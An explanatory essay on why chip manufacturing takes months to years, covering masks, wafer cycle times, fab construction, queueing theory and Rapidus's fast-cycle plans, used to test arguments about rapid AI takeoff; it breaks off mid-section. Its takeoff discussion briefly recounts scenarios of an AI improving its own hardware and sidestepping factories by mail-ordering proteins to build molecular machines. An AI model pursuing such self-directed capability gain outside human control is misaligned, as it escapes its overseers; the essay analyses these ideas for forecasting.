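# Can automation speed up chip fabrication, and how long do new fabs take to build?

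## How is a chip made, and which delays are in question?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon, often about the size of a coin, that can carry tens of billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to do arithmetic. Companies make many chips at a time on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. A wafer spends around three months in the fab, often more, and a new fab takes years to build.

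These times matter to a debate about AI takeoff, a period in which the abilities of AI systems would rise very fast. An old argument for takeoff is that if AI programs did the research to improve the chips they run on, each better chip would speed up the work on the next one, and progress would accelerate sharply. The usual reply is that somebody still has to manufacture the chips. The strength of this reply depends on what causes the manufacturing delays. Some of the delay is human-paced latency, which would shrink if something faster replaced the people doing the thinking and the work. The rest is physical latency from processing, curing, shipping and testing, which would remain however fast the thinking was.

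### Who does what

Few companies do all the work. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD decide what a chip should do and design its circuits, but don't run fabs. Foundries run fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. Intel designs chips and makes them.

Tool makers supply the production machines, which the industry calls tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners in commercial volume. These lithography machines print the finest layers of leading chips, and their lead time (the wait between ordering an item and receiving it) can run to years. Memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip's package. Z2Data's *9 Semiconductor Lead Times That Exemplify the Chip Market Right Now* names Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix among these makers.

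The shell is the fab building before fit-out. It houses the cleanroom, a space with filtered air where tools process the wafers. Dust and vibration ruin chips at nanometre scale, so the shell needs far more structure than an ordinary factory. A process, or node, is the full recipe of manufacturing steps for one generation of chips. TSMC's recent processes include N5, N3 and N2, named for 5, 3 and 2 nanometres.

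### From finished design to installed hardware

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Its designers choose the overall architecture, draw the circuits, simulate them to check that they behave as intended, and turn them into a layout of geometric shapes. Design ends with tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to be manufactured. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual development time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, and often longer.

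The foundry then needs masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 of them, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Computers first have to work out which shapes to put on each mask, because light spreads at these dimensions and a plain copy of the design would print badly. NVIDIA claims that its software does this overnight instead of in two weeks. A machine then writes the pattern with electron beams, which took an average of 12.14 hours per mask with the newer multi-beam writers in an industry survey that TMCnet reported in 2020. The full turnaround takes much longer, averaging 11 days for masks between 7 and 11 nm in the previous year's survey, which Semiconductor Engineering published. At the 2020 rate, one writer would need about 41 days to write 81 masks, so a mask shop has to run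 several writers in parallel to finish sooner. Both surveys are old, and today's masks may take more or less time.

With the masks ready, the wafers can start. A wafer is up to 300 millimetres across and no more than a millimetre thick, and it travels through the fab in a closed container with about twenty others, a batch known as a lot. Romauch and Hartl (2016), in *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*, describe the route as a large number of loops, each of which builds one layer. A typical loop goes like this:

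1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a substance that changes where light strikes it.
3. A lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist, and a developer liquid washes part of the coating away.
4. An etcher removes the film wherever the coating no longer covers it.
5. Cleaning tools strip off what is left of the coating, and measuring tools may check the result.

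The lot then repeats the loop with the next mask, often on the same tools. Early loops form the transistors, and later ones add the metal wiring above them. By the end, a lot may have travelled several kilometres inside the building. Very little of this work is still done by hand. Romauch and Hartl note that most of the equipment is automated, and that in many tools a robotic arm passes wafers from chamber to chamber under vacuum.

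Cycle time is the time from a wafer's entry into the fab to its exit as finished chips, before packaging. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021) gives an average of about 12 weeks and an upper range of 14 to 20 weeks, with up to 1,400 steps. A wafer that goes through 1,400 steps in 20 weeks averages one every 2.4 hours. Newer processes have more steps, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put the cycle time at about three months for TSMC's N5 process and well above that for the newer N3.

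Testing then shows what share of the chips on the wafer work, which is called the yield. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and an assembly plant mounts the good chips in packages, the housings that connect them to other electronics. Final assembly and test add four to eight weeks, according to the trade association ECIA. AI accelerators also need their high-bandwidth memory at this stage, so a memory shortage can delay processors that are otherwise finished.

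The packaged chip still has to go into a server, and the server into a data centre. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported in late June that OpenAI had begun testing the chip and planned to answer customer queries with it later in the year, which allows about six months at most for these steps. The data centre takes longer to build, but its owner can start before the chips are ready. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, says a large part of Google's current capital spending goes on data-centre construction for 2027 and on deposits for power turbines for 2028 and 2029.

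### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one item takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of items finished in a given period, which for a fab means wafers per month. People often confuse the two, which leads to mistakes in the takeoff argument.

One phase of a TSMC 3 nm fab makes 25,000 wafers a month at full output, according to the newsletter Global Semi Research. That is about 35 wafers an hour, around the clock. If the cycle time, or how long each wafer spends in the fab, is four months, about 100,000 unfinished wafers are inside at any moment. If the owner doubles the number of tools, output rises to 70 wafers an hour, but each wafer still takes four months. If engineers instead halve the cycle time and change nothing else, a new chip arrives two months sooner, but the fab still finishes 35 wafers an hour once production settles.

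A researcher who wants to test ideas in silicon one after another, learning from each, cares about latency, while someone who wants to run a million more AI systems cares about throughput.

A tool can limit how many wafers a fab produces each month while barely affecting how long each wafer takes. Before N3 went into production, SemiAnalysis estimated that each wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and that a fab with ten EUV scanners could process only about 15,000 such wafers a month. Ten scanners have a total of 432,000 minutes in a 30-day month, so each wafer can get at most 29 minutes of scanner time. That is a small part of the more than three months it takes to make a wafer, much of which the wafer spends in queues. But a fab that wants more wafers per month than its scanners can expose has to buy more scanners.

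A fab can also make more chips by keeping its existing tools busy for more of the time, if they have idle time. Utilization is the share of its available time for which a tool is busy. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) counts the industry's fabs as full above 80%. During the chip shortage of the early 2020s they ran above 95%, which left little room to increase output this way.

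### Four delays

Designing a chip and processing a wafer are the two shorter delays. Developing a new manufacturing process and building a new fab take longer.

Engineers develop a process by finding settings that work together across hundreds of steps. They do this in learning cycles, in which they change the process, run wafers, measure the result and decide on the next change. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the full generation after N2, build the capacity and ramp it up. The ramp is the period in which a new fab's output and yield rise to their planned levels. Wei's figure already includes the time to build the fabs. TSMC plans early "risk" production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

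Each process takes five to seven years to develop, but new ones arrive more often than that. TSMC used to release one every 18 to 24 months, and AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* described the gap growing to about two and a half years for N3 and three for N2. The gap between releases reflects throughput, while development time is latency. To release a new generation every three years, the company must be developing about two at once.

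Estimates of how long a new fab takes differ, partly because they use different start and end points. In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association put it at 18 to 24 months on average. In 2021, Will Hunt, then an analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that once the builder has land and permits, the shell takes a year or more, installing and qualifying the tools takes about another year, and reaching volume production takes at least three more months. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production.

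Wei's figure is probably the best guide for leading-edge fabs, since it is recent and TSMC builds many of them. He had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips himself. But his comments to investors about TSMC's own spending are consistent with that figure. TrendForce reports that he expects 2026 capital spending to add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027.

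| Delay | Rough length | When it has to be repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 18 to 24 months, often longer | For every new design |
| Processing a wafer | 3 to 5 months, plus 1 to 2 for packaging and test | For every wafer, including the first wafers of a new design and full trial runs of a new process |
| Developing a process | 5 to 7 years, including capacity and ramp | For every new generation |
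| Building a fab | 2 to 3 years, plus 1 to 2 of ramp | For every expansion that existing fabs cannot absorb |

A better chip design does not usually need a new manufacturing process, let alone a new fab. According to TSMC figures cited by CSET, the company made 10,761 different products with 272 process technologies in 2019, or about 40 products for each technology. Even switching to a newer process does not always require a new building. For example, TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips.

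### Where the thinking stops

It would be convenient if design were all human-paced and manufacturing all physical, but most of the delays mix the two.

Design is the stage closest to pure thinking, and AI has already shortened parts of it. Nvidia has to redo its library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which it assembles a chip, for each new manufacturing process. This used to take eight engineers ten months. One graphics processor now does it overnight, the company claims in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, although its chief scientist also says that AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people. OpenAI makes a bigger claim, that its own models helped take its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. It is unclear when those nine months began, because OpenAI and its partner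 Broadcom had already been working together for more than 18 months when they announced their agreement in October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported.

The two weeks of computing for a mask doesn't fit either label well, because no one did the work by hand and physics didn't fix how long it took. Faster processors shorten this step, as expected under the takeoff argument, but they don't shorten the hours an electron beam takes to write the mask.

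In process development, the time engineers spend on analysis depends on how fast people work, while the time they spend waiting for wafers depends mostly on physical processes. Building a new fab involves both kinds of delay. Permit reviews and manual work depend on how fast people work, but builders also have to wait for concrete to cure and tools to arrive.

Even if AI cut the time needed to design a new chip to an afternoon, the chip would still take four to seven months to make using an existing process in an existing fab. This estimate adds up the figures above for masks, wafers, packaging and final tests.

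## Would faster researchers alone speed up chip progress?

Faster researchers would speed up chip progress, but only until physical steps took up nearly all the time between chip generations. The possible gain before then depends on how much of that time goes to thinking and how much to waiting for those steps. The thought experiment behind the takeoff argument has no such limit because it assumes that factories speed up along with the researchers.

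### Researchers who run on their own chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, set out the thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a blog post from a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, though he used the name loosely to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. He then supposed that the researchers were uploads, human minds that run as software on the chips they develop.

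Unlike human researchers, uploads would think twice as fast on chips that were twice as fast. If each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months' worth of research, the first would take 18 calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half.

In the mathematical version, *t* is calendar time and *y* is the time the researchers experience. In the ordinary world the two pass at the same rate, and computing speed grows as *e^t*. Yudkowsky's step was to make speed depend on experienced time instead, so that it grows as *e^y*. Since experienced time passes at a rate set by the speed of the chips, this gives

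dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As *t* approaches C, *y* goes to infinity, so the researchers would get through unlimited research before a fixed date. Yudkowsky didn't believe that this could happen, since known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. He wanted to show how much the shape of the curve changes when researchers run on their own products.

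He listed what the scenario takes for granted:

- Everyone runs on the chips, including the people who buy them and the people who invest in the factories, so the whole economy speeds up.
- Robotics keeps improving at the same pace, which gives the researchers fast hands and fast sensors.
- Chip technology has not yet reached its physical limits.
- Each new generation of chips makes a single mind run faster, and doesn't just make room for more minds.

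He called all this "not the tiniest bit realistic" and found it a dull way to think about AI because it covers faster minds but not smarter ones.

Under the assumption about robots, fabs would not hold back progress. If everything in a fab sped up as much as the minds did, three months of wafer processing would become six weeks, and then three weeks. Yudkowsky wrote that if robots improve more slowly than chips, the curve for robots should replace the curve for chips in the equation. But faster robots don't make a chemical reaction on the wafer finish sooner. A commenter on the post also doubted that faster design would get Intel very far, because fabs are so expensive and the company depends on the rest of the economy.

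### Adding the time in the fab

A simple formula puts the fab back in. Let H be the thinking that one generation of chips requires, measured in months at today's speed of thought. Let s be the speed of thought compared with today, and P the physical latency. Then the time for one generation is

T = H/s + P.

Suppose H is 18 months and s doubles with each generation. If P is zero, the generations take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky gave the same sum in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a deliberately naive extrapolation.

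If P is six months, the generations take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching six months but never going below it. Progress therefore levels off at four times its starting speed. Six months is a reasonable figure for a new design on an existing process, because such a chip takes four to seven months to make. It is too low for a new process, which needs many rounds of trial wafers.

The speedup depends on how much of each generation is physical latency. The table divides a 24-month generation between thinking and physical latency in different ways, again with the speed of thought doubling every generation. At today's speed of thought, ten generations would take 20 years.

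| Physical latency in the 24 months | Greatest possible speed-up | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 4 years |
| 3 months | 8 times | 6 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 8 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 12 years |
| 18 months | 1.3 times | 16 years |

Even three months of physical latency is enough to prevent the explosion, but progress would still speed up a great deal. Ten doublings, which make chips about a thousand times as fast, would take six years instead of 20.

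This pattern is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors. If a fraction *p* of a job can run *s* times faster and the rest can't speed up, the whole job runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large *s* is, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p). If thinking takes 18 months of a 24-month generation, *p* is three quarters and the limit is a fourfold speedup.

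The law changes the result of a thought experiment that Yudkowsky proposed in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined giving the uploads chips from six doublings in the future, without any of the knowledge behind them, and concluded that progress would become 64 times as fast. With six months of physical latency, it would become only 3.8 times as fast. In 2013 he put a harder case to people who extrapolate Moore's law by the calendar, asking whether minds that think a million times faster than ours would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips. They surely wouldn't, but they would still have to wait six months for the chips after about 47 seconds of thinking.

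### Engineers already use computers

The opposite objection is that chip engineers already work on computers, so better chips already help to produce better chips, and the result has been steady progress with no explosion. Yudkowsky attributed this view to a commenter, Tim Tyler, who replied that he hadn't put it quite like that but was happy to defend it. Tyler added that Intel's chips also help Intel indirectly, through other people who use them to write software or design components.

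To estimate how much computers affect the pace, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using machines from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that a chip generation would take 19 months with the older machines and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. If so, the existing feedback loop is weak, because the engineers' own thinking sets the pace and better computers barely change it. He said he had never worked at Intel, and invited corrections from anyone who had.

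A commenter named Jed, who said he had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, thought that chip progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. Part of the reason is that the slowest signal paths through a circuit limit a chip's speed. Engineers find these paths by simulating the physics, and better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster.

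For process development, though, he assumed no gain. He called this very conservative, but said the work needs a lot of physical experiments, many of which wouldn't go faster. He also saw little commercial sense in redesigning much the same chip hundreds of times as often, when the process limits how many transistors fit on it. Intel would probably use the extra computing to try more radical designs.

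This is one former employee's rough estimate, nearly 18 years old, but it is better informed than Yudkowsky's guess. It suggests that Yudkowsky underrated the existing loop in design. It also supports the division in the formula, since Jed expected design and simulation to speed up and physical experiments to stay slow.

### If each generation needs more thought

Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length for years, even though engineers' computers had become far faster, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. In the formula, H had grown about as fast as computing speed. If H doubles whenever s doubles, the thinking always takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate, with or without a fab.

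Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains some evidence that the situation is less bad than that. Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive chip generations, but computing power doubled faster than the investment did. Suppose H grows by half each generation while the speed of thought doubles. With six months of physical latency, the generations take 24, 19.5, 16.1 and 13.6 months. Generation times still approach six months, but more slowly.

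It is also doubtful that each new generation of chips would make AI researchers think faster. Yudkowsky noted that processors had hardly become faster at carrying out steps in sequence since 2004. Later chips mostly do more things at once, which would allow more AI researchers rather than faster ones. He thought that adding researchers would help less than speeding them up, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. As evidence, he pointed out that Intel had not doubled the pace of its new chips by hiring twice as many researchers.

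The doublings could also stop. Yudkowsky considered a case in which human researchers would have been stuck for ten years, from 2020 to 2030, before a breakthrough let chips improve again. On his assumptions, uploads running 64 times as fast would do those ten years of work in 57 days. But if the human researchers would have spent five of those years waiting for experiments, the uploads would need five years and a month.

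A permanent end to the doublings would affect how often new designs appear less than it seems. With six months of physical latency, three doublings already make progress 2.9 times as fast, and the maximum is four times. Later doublings add little because there is hardly any thinking time left to save.

### Can the physical part shrink?

The formula's weakest assumption is that P stays fixed. Researchers who spent most of their time waiting for wafers would work on shortening the wait. Yudkowsky made this argument about laboratory equipment in general. He wrote that nobody has had much reason to build very fast equipment while slow human brains were the limit. If the equipment became the limit, investment would move to it.

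He offered a way to tell whether thinking time or equipment time limits research today. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that they are short of thinking time. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast might only frustrate them more. By this test, a fab is more like a telescope than an ordinary laboratory, because it runs around the clock and its tools are almost never idle when demand is high. Most of a fab's wafers are for sale, so busy tools don't prove that research is waiting for them. But researchers who want more trial wafers have to compete with paying customers for the same tools or buy their own.

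The result depends heavily on how far P can fall. If it drops once, from six months to three, the greatest possible speed-up rises from four times to eight. If it instead falls by 20% with every generation, the explosion returns. The first four generations take 24, 13.8, 8.3 and 5.3 months, and infinitely many fit into five and a half years. So the takeoff argument needs physical latency to keep shrinking by a steady proportion, but not to be zero.

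That can't go on for long. By the twentieth generation, P would be less than three days, and a chip would have to go through everything from mask-making to the final tests in that time. Before then, P would reach a minimum set by the time the tools need to process a wafer. Time spent in queues is easier to remove than time spent in a tool, so the minimum depends on how much of the wait is queueing.

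Analysis can also replace some of the waiting for trial wafers. Suppose engineers could skip one three-month round of trial wafers by doing 30 extra months of analysis. No company would make that trade today, but researchers who think 64 times as fast would finish the analysis in two weeks and save about two and a half months. This only works where theory or simulation can predict the results of the trial, and engineers still run trial wafers because such predictions are often not possible.

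Companies can also overlap generations, as TSMC does when it develops about two processes at once. Two alternating teams could produce a new chip every three months even if each chip had six months of physical latency. But each team would have to start before the other's latest chips came back, so it couldn't learn from those chips or run on them, which would weaken the feedback that the takeoff argument relies on.

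Better equipment also takes time to build, as Yudkowsky noted in reply to his own argument. He compared this delay to one in a nuclear reactor, where a few of the neutrons that keep the reaction going come out late. In the first reactor, in 1942, these late neutrons were only 0.6% of the total, but the reaction needed them to grow, so it doubled only every two minutes. If it hadn't needed them, the same rate of multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second.

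Yudkowsky's last argument was that an AI could avoid factories altogether. If it could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, he expected it could soon order custom proteins by mail and use them to build molecular machines, which would then make faster processors. AI systems such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no such machines have followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a far more capable AI in mind, but it shows that predicting the structures was not the only hard part.

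### Chips that already exist

Much of the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) concerned growth that doesn't require new chips. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, considered a project that could run copies of human brains as software for less than skilled people's wages. He treated the amount of hardware as fixed in the short run, so the project's research output would depend on how many of these researchers it could run on each computer. The researchers could raise that number by improving their own software. A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large part of the country's server farms, so the project wouldn't need fabs to speed up.

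Hanson also expected software minds to work on better chips and speed up the whole economy. But he thought growth would settle at a new, faster rate, as it had after the arrival of farming and of industry. Chip progress also settles at a new, faster rate if P is fixed, although Hanson argued from economic history, not production times. He was more sceptical about factories. He wrote that manufacturers would like to automate all their production, but rely on expensive skilled labour because they don't know how to do without it. He also doubted that production would move out of big central plants, which are often cheaper because output grows faster than cost as a plant gets bigger.

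By 2013 Yudkowsky had largely abandoned the idea that chip progress would cause a takeoff. He recalled asking at 17 what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI would spread to existing hardware before waiting for "Intel-style factories", because new chips took so long to bring any benefit. On this view, slow fabs don't protect against a takeoff driven by software, but they become a limit once the AI has used up the gains from better algorithms and existing chips.

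## Why does a wafer spend months in an automated fab?

A wafer takes months to get through a fab mainly because it spends most of that time waiting. Some of the waiting is for slow repairs or engineers' decisions. Much of the rest is queueing, which fab owners accept because they want to keep their expensive tools busy.

### What people still do

Machines already do most of the routine work in a modern fab. Cars with hoists run on rails under the ceiling and carry lots from tool to tool. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 5 nm chips went into production, reports that large fabs have up to 10 kilometres of rail, with several hundred cars. Dispatching software picks each tool's next lot, and the tool runs its recipe without help.

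A wafer spends some of its time in the fab waiting for people, who maintain and repair the tools and decide what to do with a lot when something looks wrong. An engineer can put the lot on hold, and it stays on a shelf until somebody deals with it. INFICON, which sells software to fabs, advises them in *10 More Recommendations for Improving* to alert more than one person about each planned hold and to keep tools running through shift changes.

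Some fabs still need people to load the tools. Robinson (2025), in *FabTime Newsletter*, describes tools that sit idle while lots wait because no operator is free. One of her readers reported a greater shortage of people than of equipment in most areas of the fab.

Maintenance was also less advanced than the transport system. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) reported that production equipment was missing its targets for reliability and availability, and urged fabs to predict more faults instead of reacting to them.

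### Where the days go

Fabs compare cycle times across processes by dividing the number of days by the number of mask layers. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. At the average rate, the 81 masks of TSMC's 5 nm process would take 81 to 122 days, which roughly agrees with the cycle time of about three months given earlier.

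Faster tools have not shortened total production time because the number of steps grew faster than the tools improved. A 28 nm chip had 40 to 50 layers and took roughly 40 days, while a 7 nm chip was forecast to have 80 to 85 layers and take 80 to 85 days. Meanwhile, the older kind of lithography scanner went from 100 wafers an hour to 275.

Two fabs have provided detailed records of how lots spend their time. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) studied about 16,000 lots that went through a Bosch fab in Germany in 2018. Half of them spent more than 70% of their time waiting. Cycle times ranged from several days to several months, partly because the products differed.

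Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, broke the time down further for 22 lots on a production line at the disk-drive maker Seagate. The lots took 23.4 days on average, but the fastest took 10 days and the slowest 46. The average lot spent its time like this:

| Activity | Share of cycle time | Days |
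|---|---|---|
| Processing | 20% | 4.7 |
| Waiting in racks for a tool | 29% | 6.7 |
| Everything else, including transport, loading, holds and rework | 51% | 11.9 |

Neither fab makes leading-edge chips, and both use 200 mm wafers instead of the 300 mm wafers in newer fabs. Newer fabs have more automated transport, so the last row is probably smaller there.

For a leading-edge fab, processing time has to be estimated more roughly, using the X-factor, which is the ratio of cycle time to pure processing time. INFICON lists the X-factor and days per mask layer as the two main benchmarks. In the industry forum thread *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded assumed an X-factor of 3 to 5. If that is right, a wafer with a cycle time of 90 days needs only 18 to 30 days of processing.

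Even the processing time includes some waiting, because no wafer leaves a machine until its whole lot is done. In Leachman's example, a scanner needs only one minute per wafer, but it can still take 45 minutes before the robot can collect the lot.

### Why wafers wait

Wafers return to the same tools many times, unlike cars on an assembly line, which pass each station once. A typical route at Seagate has 646 steps, but the line has only 57 kinds of operation, so a lot (a batch of wafers) goes through each kind about 11 times on average. If the fab bought separate tools for every visit, most would stand idle much of the time, so lots on their fifth loop share tools with lots on their fiftieth and delay each other.

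Breakdowns make this worse. Lots pile up in front of a broken tool, and after the repair they reach the next tools in a bunch. INFICON says the length of breakdowns matters more than their frequency. Suppose a tool is down 10% of the time. If it stops for six minutes every hour, hardly any lots pile up, but if it stops for 17 hours once a week, most of a day's lots do.

Some tools cause bunching even when they work perfectly. A furnace may process several lots at once, so the first lot to arrive waits for the others, and then they all move to the next tool together.

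A fab could avoid most of the queueing by running its tools at low utilization. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that such a fab could get close to pure processing times. But it would need more tools to make the same number of wafers. According to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, fabs therefore work very hard to manage cycle time but don't try to minimize it.

### How busy tools make queues

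Two results from queueing theory explain what a fab gives up when it keeps its tools busy. The simpler one is Little's law:

N = X × C,

where N is the average number of wafers in the fab, X is the throughput, and C is the average cycle time. This is where the 100,000 unfinished wafers came from in the earlier example of a TSMC fab with a cycle time of four months. The law holds for any fab in which starts and finishes balance over time, however it arranges its work. It doesn't explain why the cycle time is four months, though.

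The mathematician John Kingman found an approximation for the wait at a single tool:

W ≈ V × ρ/(1 − ρ) × t, where V = (a² + s²)/2.

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the average time a lot waits before the tool starts on it.
- t is the average processing time.
- ρ is the tool's utilization, written as a fraction.
- a measures how irregularly lots arrive. It is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals, divided by the average time between arrivals.
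- s measures how much processing times vary, calculated in the same way.
- V combines the two into a single variability factor.

If lots arrived at even intervals and all took the same time to process, V would be zero and no lot would have to wait, even at 99% utilization. Queues form when several lots arrive together or one takes unusually long. The tool can clear the backlog only in its spare time, which is the 1 − ρ in the formula.

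Suppose V is 1. At 90% utilization, a lot waits nine times its processing time, so the step takes 10 times the processing time. At 80%, the lot waits four times its processing time, so the step takes five times the processing time. Lowering utilization from 90% to 80% therefore halves the time for the step but cuts the tool's output by 11%. To recover the lost output at 80% utilization, the owner would need an eighth more tools.

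The table shows how long a step takes, as a multiple of its processing time. The three-tool column uses an exact formula for tools that share one queue, with random arrivals and processing times.

| Utilization | Output compared with 90% | One tool, V = 1 | One tool, V = 0.5 | Three tools, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 89% | 5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 100% | 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
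| 95% | 106% | 20 | 10.5 | 7 |

Sharing a queue helps because a lot can go to whichever tool is free first. With ten tools sharing a queue, the step would take only 1.7 times its processing time at 90% utilization. INFICON therefore advises fabs to keep at least three tools in each part when they split a large tool group. Fabs can split a group for technical reasons, such as when only some of its tools are qualified to run a recipe.

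The formula also assumes that each arrival and each processing time is independent of the one before. At Bosch, Manafzadeh Dizbin found that slow jobs tended to follow slow jobs, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. But Robinson points out that the formula overestimates waits at extremely high utilization, because a real fab limits the number of lots inside it.

INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* tested the theory on a year and a half of factory data and found a much weaker pattern than expected. The correlation between utilization and cycle time was −0.10, while the theory predicts a positive one. One reason is that some tool groups get extra staff when they become busy, which offsets the longer queue. The correlation between variation in processing times and cycle time was only 0.13 overall, but reached 0.83 for one type of equipment.

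These results mix weekly averages from very different tools, so they don't show that a fab could run a particular tool group closer to capacity without longer queues. They are a good reason not to predict a whole fab's cycle time from its utilization alone. They also suggest that a fab can shorten its queues by making its work more regular, without reducing output.

### Moving some wafers to the front

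A fab can finish a few wafers sooner by making them a hot lot, which goes to the front of each queue. The tools run at their usual speed, but the lot skips most of the waiting. Foundries charge extra for hot lots.

This only works for a small share of the lots. On the single tool at 90% utilization with V equal to 1, lots take an average of 10 times their processing time when none have priority. If 5% of lots have priority but never interrupt a lot already started, they take 1.9 times their processing time and the others take 10.4. If half of the lots have priority, they take 2.6 times and the others take 17.4. The average stays at 10 in both cases because priority moves the waiting from some lots to others.

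The calculation leaves out some of the drawbacks of hot lots. A fab may hold a tool idle for a hot lot that is about to arrive, or change the tool's settings early for it. Robinson says hot lots make the flow more irregular and sometimes reduce capacity. She still thinks breakdowns, utilization and product mix affect cycle time more than hot lots do in most fabs.

Smaller lots shorten the wait for all customers, since each wafer waits for fewer others in its lot. But they require more hoist trips and more loading. Romauch and Hartl explain that a tool with several vacuum chambers usually has two entry locks, and each lot occupies one of them. With smaller lots, the tool has to change lots more often, and the locks can become the bottleneck.

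A fab can also replace its batch tools, such as furnaces, with tools that process one wafer at a time. Wafers then don't have to wait for a batch to fill, and they don't all reach the next tool at once. A slide by Ishimaru, of the Japanese foundry Rapidus, cites a simulation from 2000 in which this change cut cycle time by about 40%. Also reducing lots from 25 wafers to 13 brought the cut to about 60%. The simulation was by A. Koike, apparently the Atsuyoshi Koike who now runs Rapidus.

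### Rapidus tries it

Rapidus is building its business on short cycle times. At a conference in 2025, the company said it would make 2 nm chips in 50 days instead of the typical 120, and hot lots in 15 (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Going from 120 days to 50 is a 58% reduction, very close to the result of the old simulation.

Rapidus broke ground on its fab in Hokkaido in September 2023 and started its first lot at the end of June 2025. It had working 2 nm transistors 12 days later, according to Converge Digest. That is an impressive start for a new fab, but it doesn't show that the company can make finished chips in 15 days. Engineers can test transistors before a wafer has all its wiring, and heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* notes that first runs usually contain small chips with simple memory cells. The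 fab was also nearly empty, so the lot had hardly any others to wait for.

Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that the building is finished, the tools are running, and testing has moved from single machines to the movement of wafers between them. The hoists travel on a grid across the ceiling instead of along a fixed track, which should give them more ways around each other. But the 50 days won't really be tested until customers' wafers fill the fab. Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027 at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*.

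Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says some tools process fewer wafers per hour when they take one at a time, and that the equipment is more complex and expensive. It also warns that cycle times could get longer, which would happen if Rapidus bought too few of the slower tools and wafers had to queue for them. The company expects fewer defects and better yield because engineers can adjust the process after each wafer. Rapidus (2025) gives this as a reason for the design, so speed is not its only purpose.

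If Rapidus succeeds, researchers will benefit more than ordinary customers, because they could send a few test wafers through as hot lots. The previous section used a physical latency of six months for a new chip on an existing process. Cutting the fab's part from 120 days to 15 would reduce the latency to about two and a half months, if masks, packaging and tests still take as long. The maximum speed-up in chip progress would then rise from four times to nearly ten.

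### Better schedules and fewer people

AI could also shorten queues by making better choices about which lot goes next. These choices are hard because one made at a single tool can affect queues hundreds of steps later. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues trained AI agents to make them for a whole fab (*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, 2026). They tested the agents in a simulator based on real factory data, not in a running fab.

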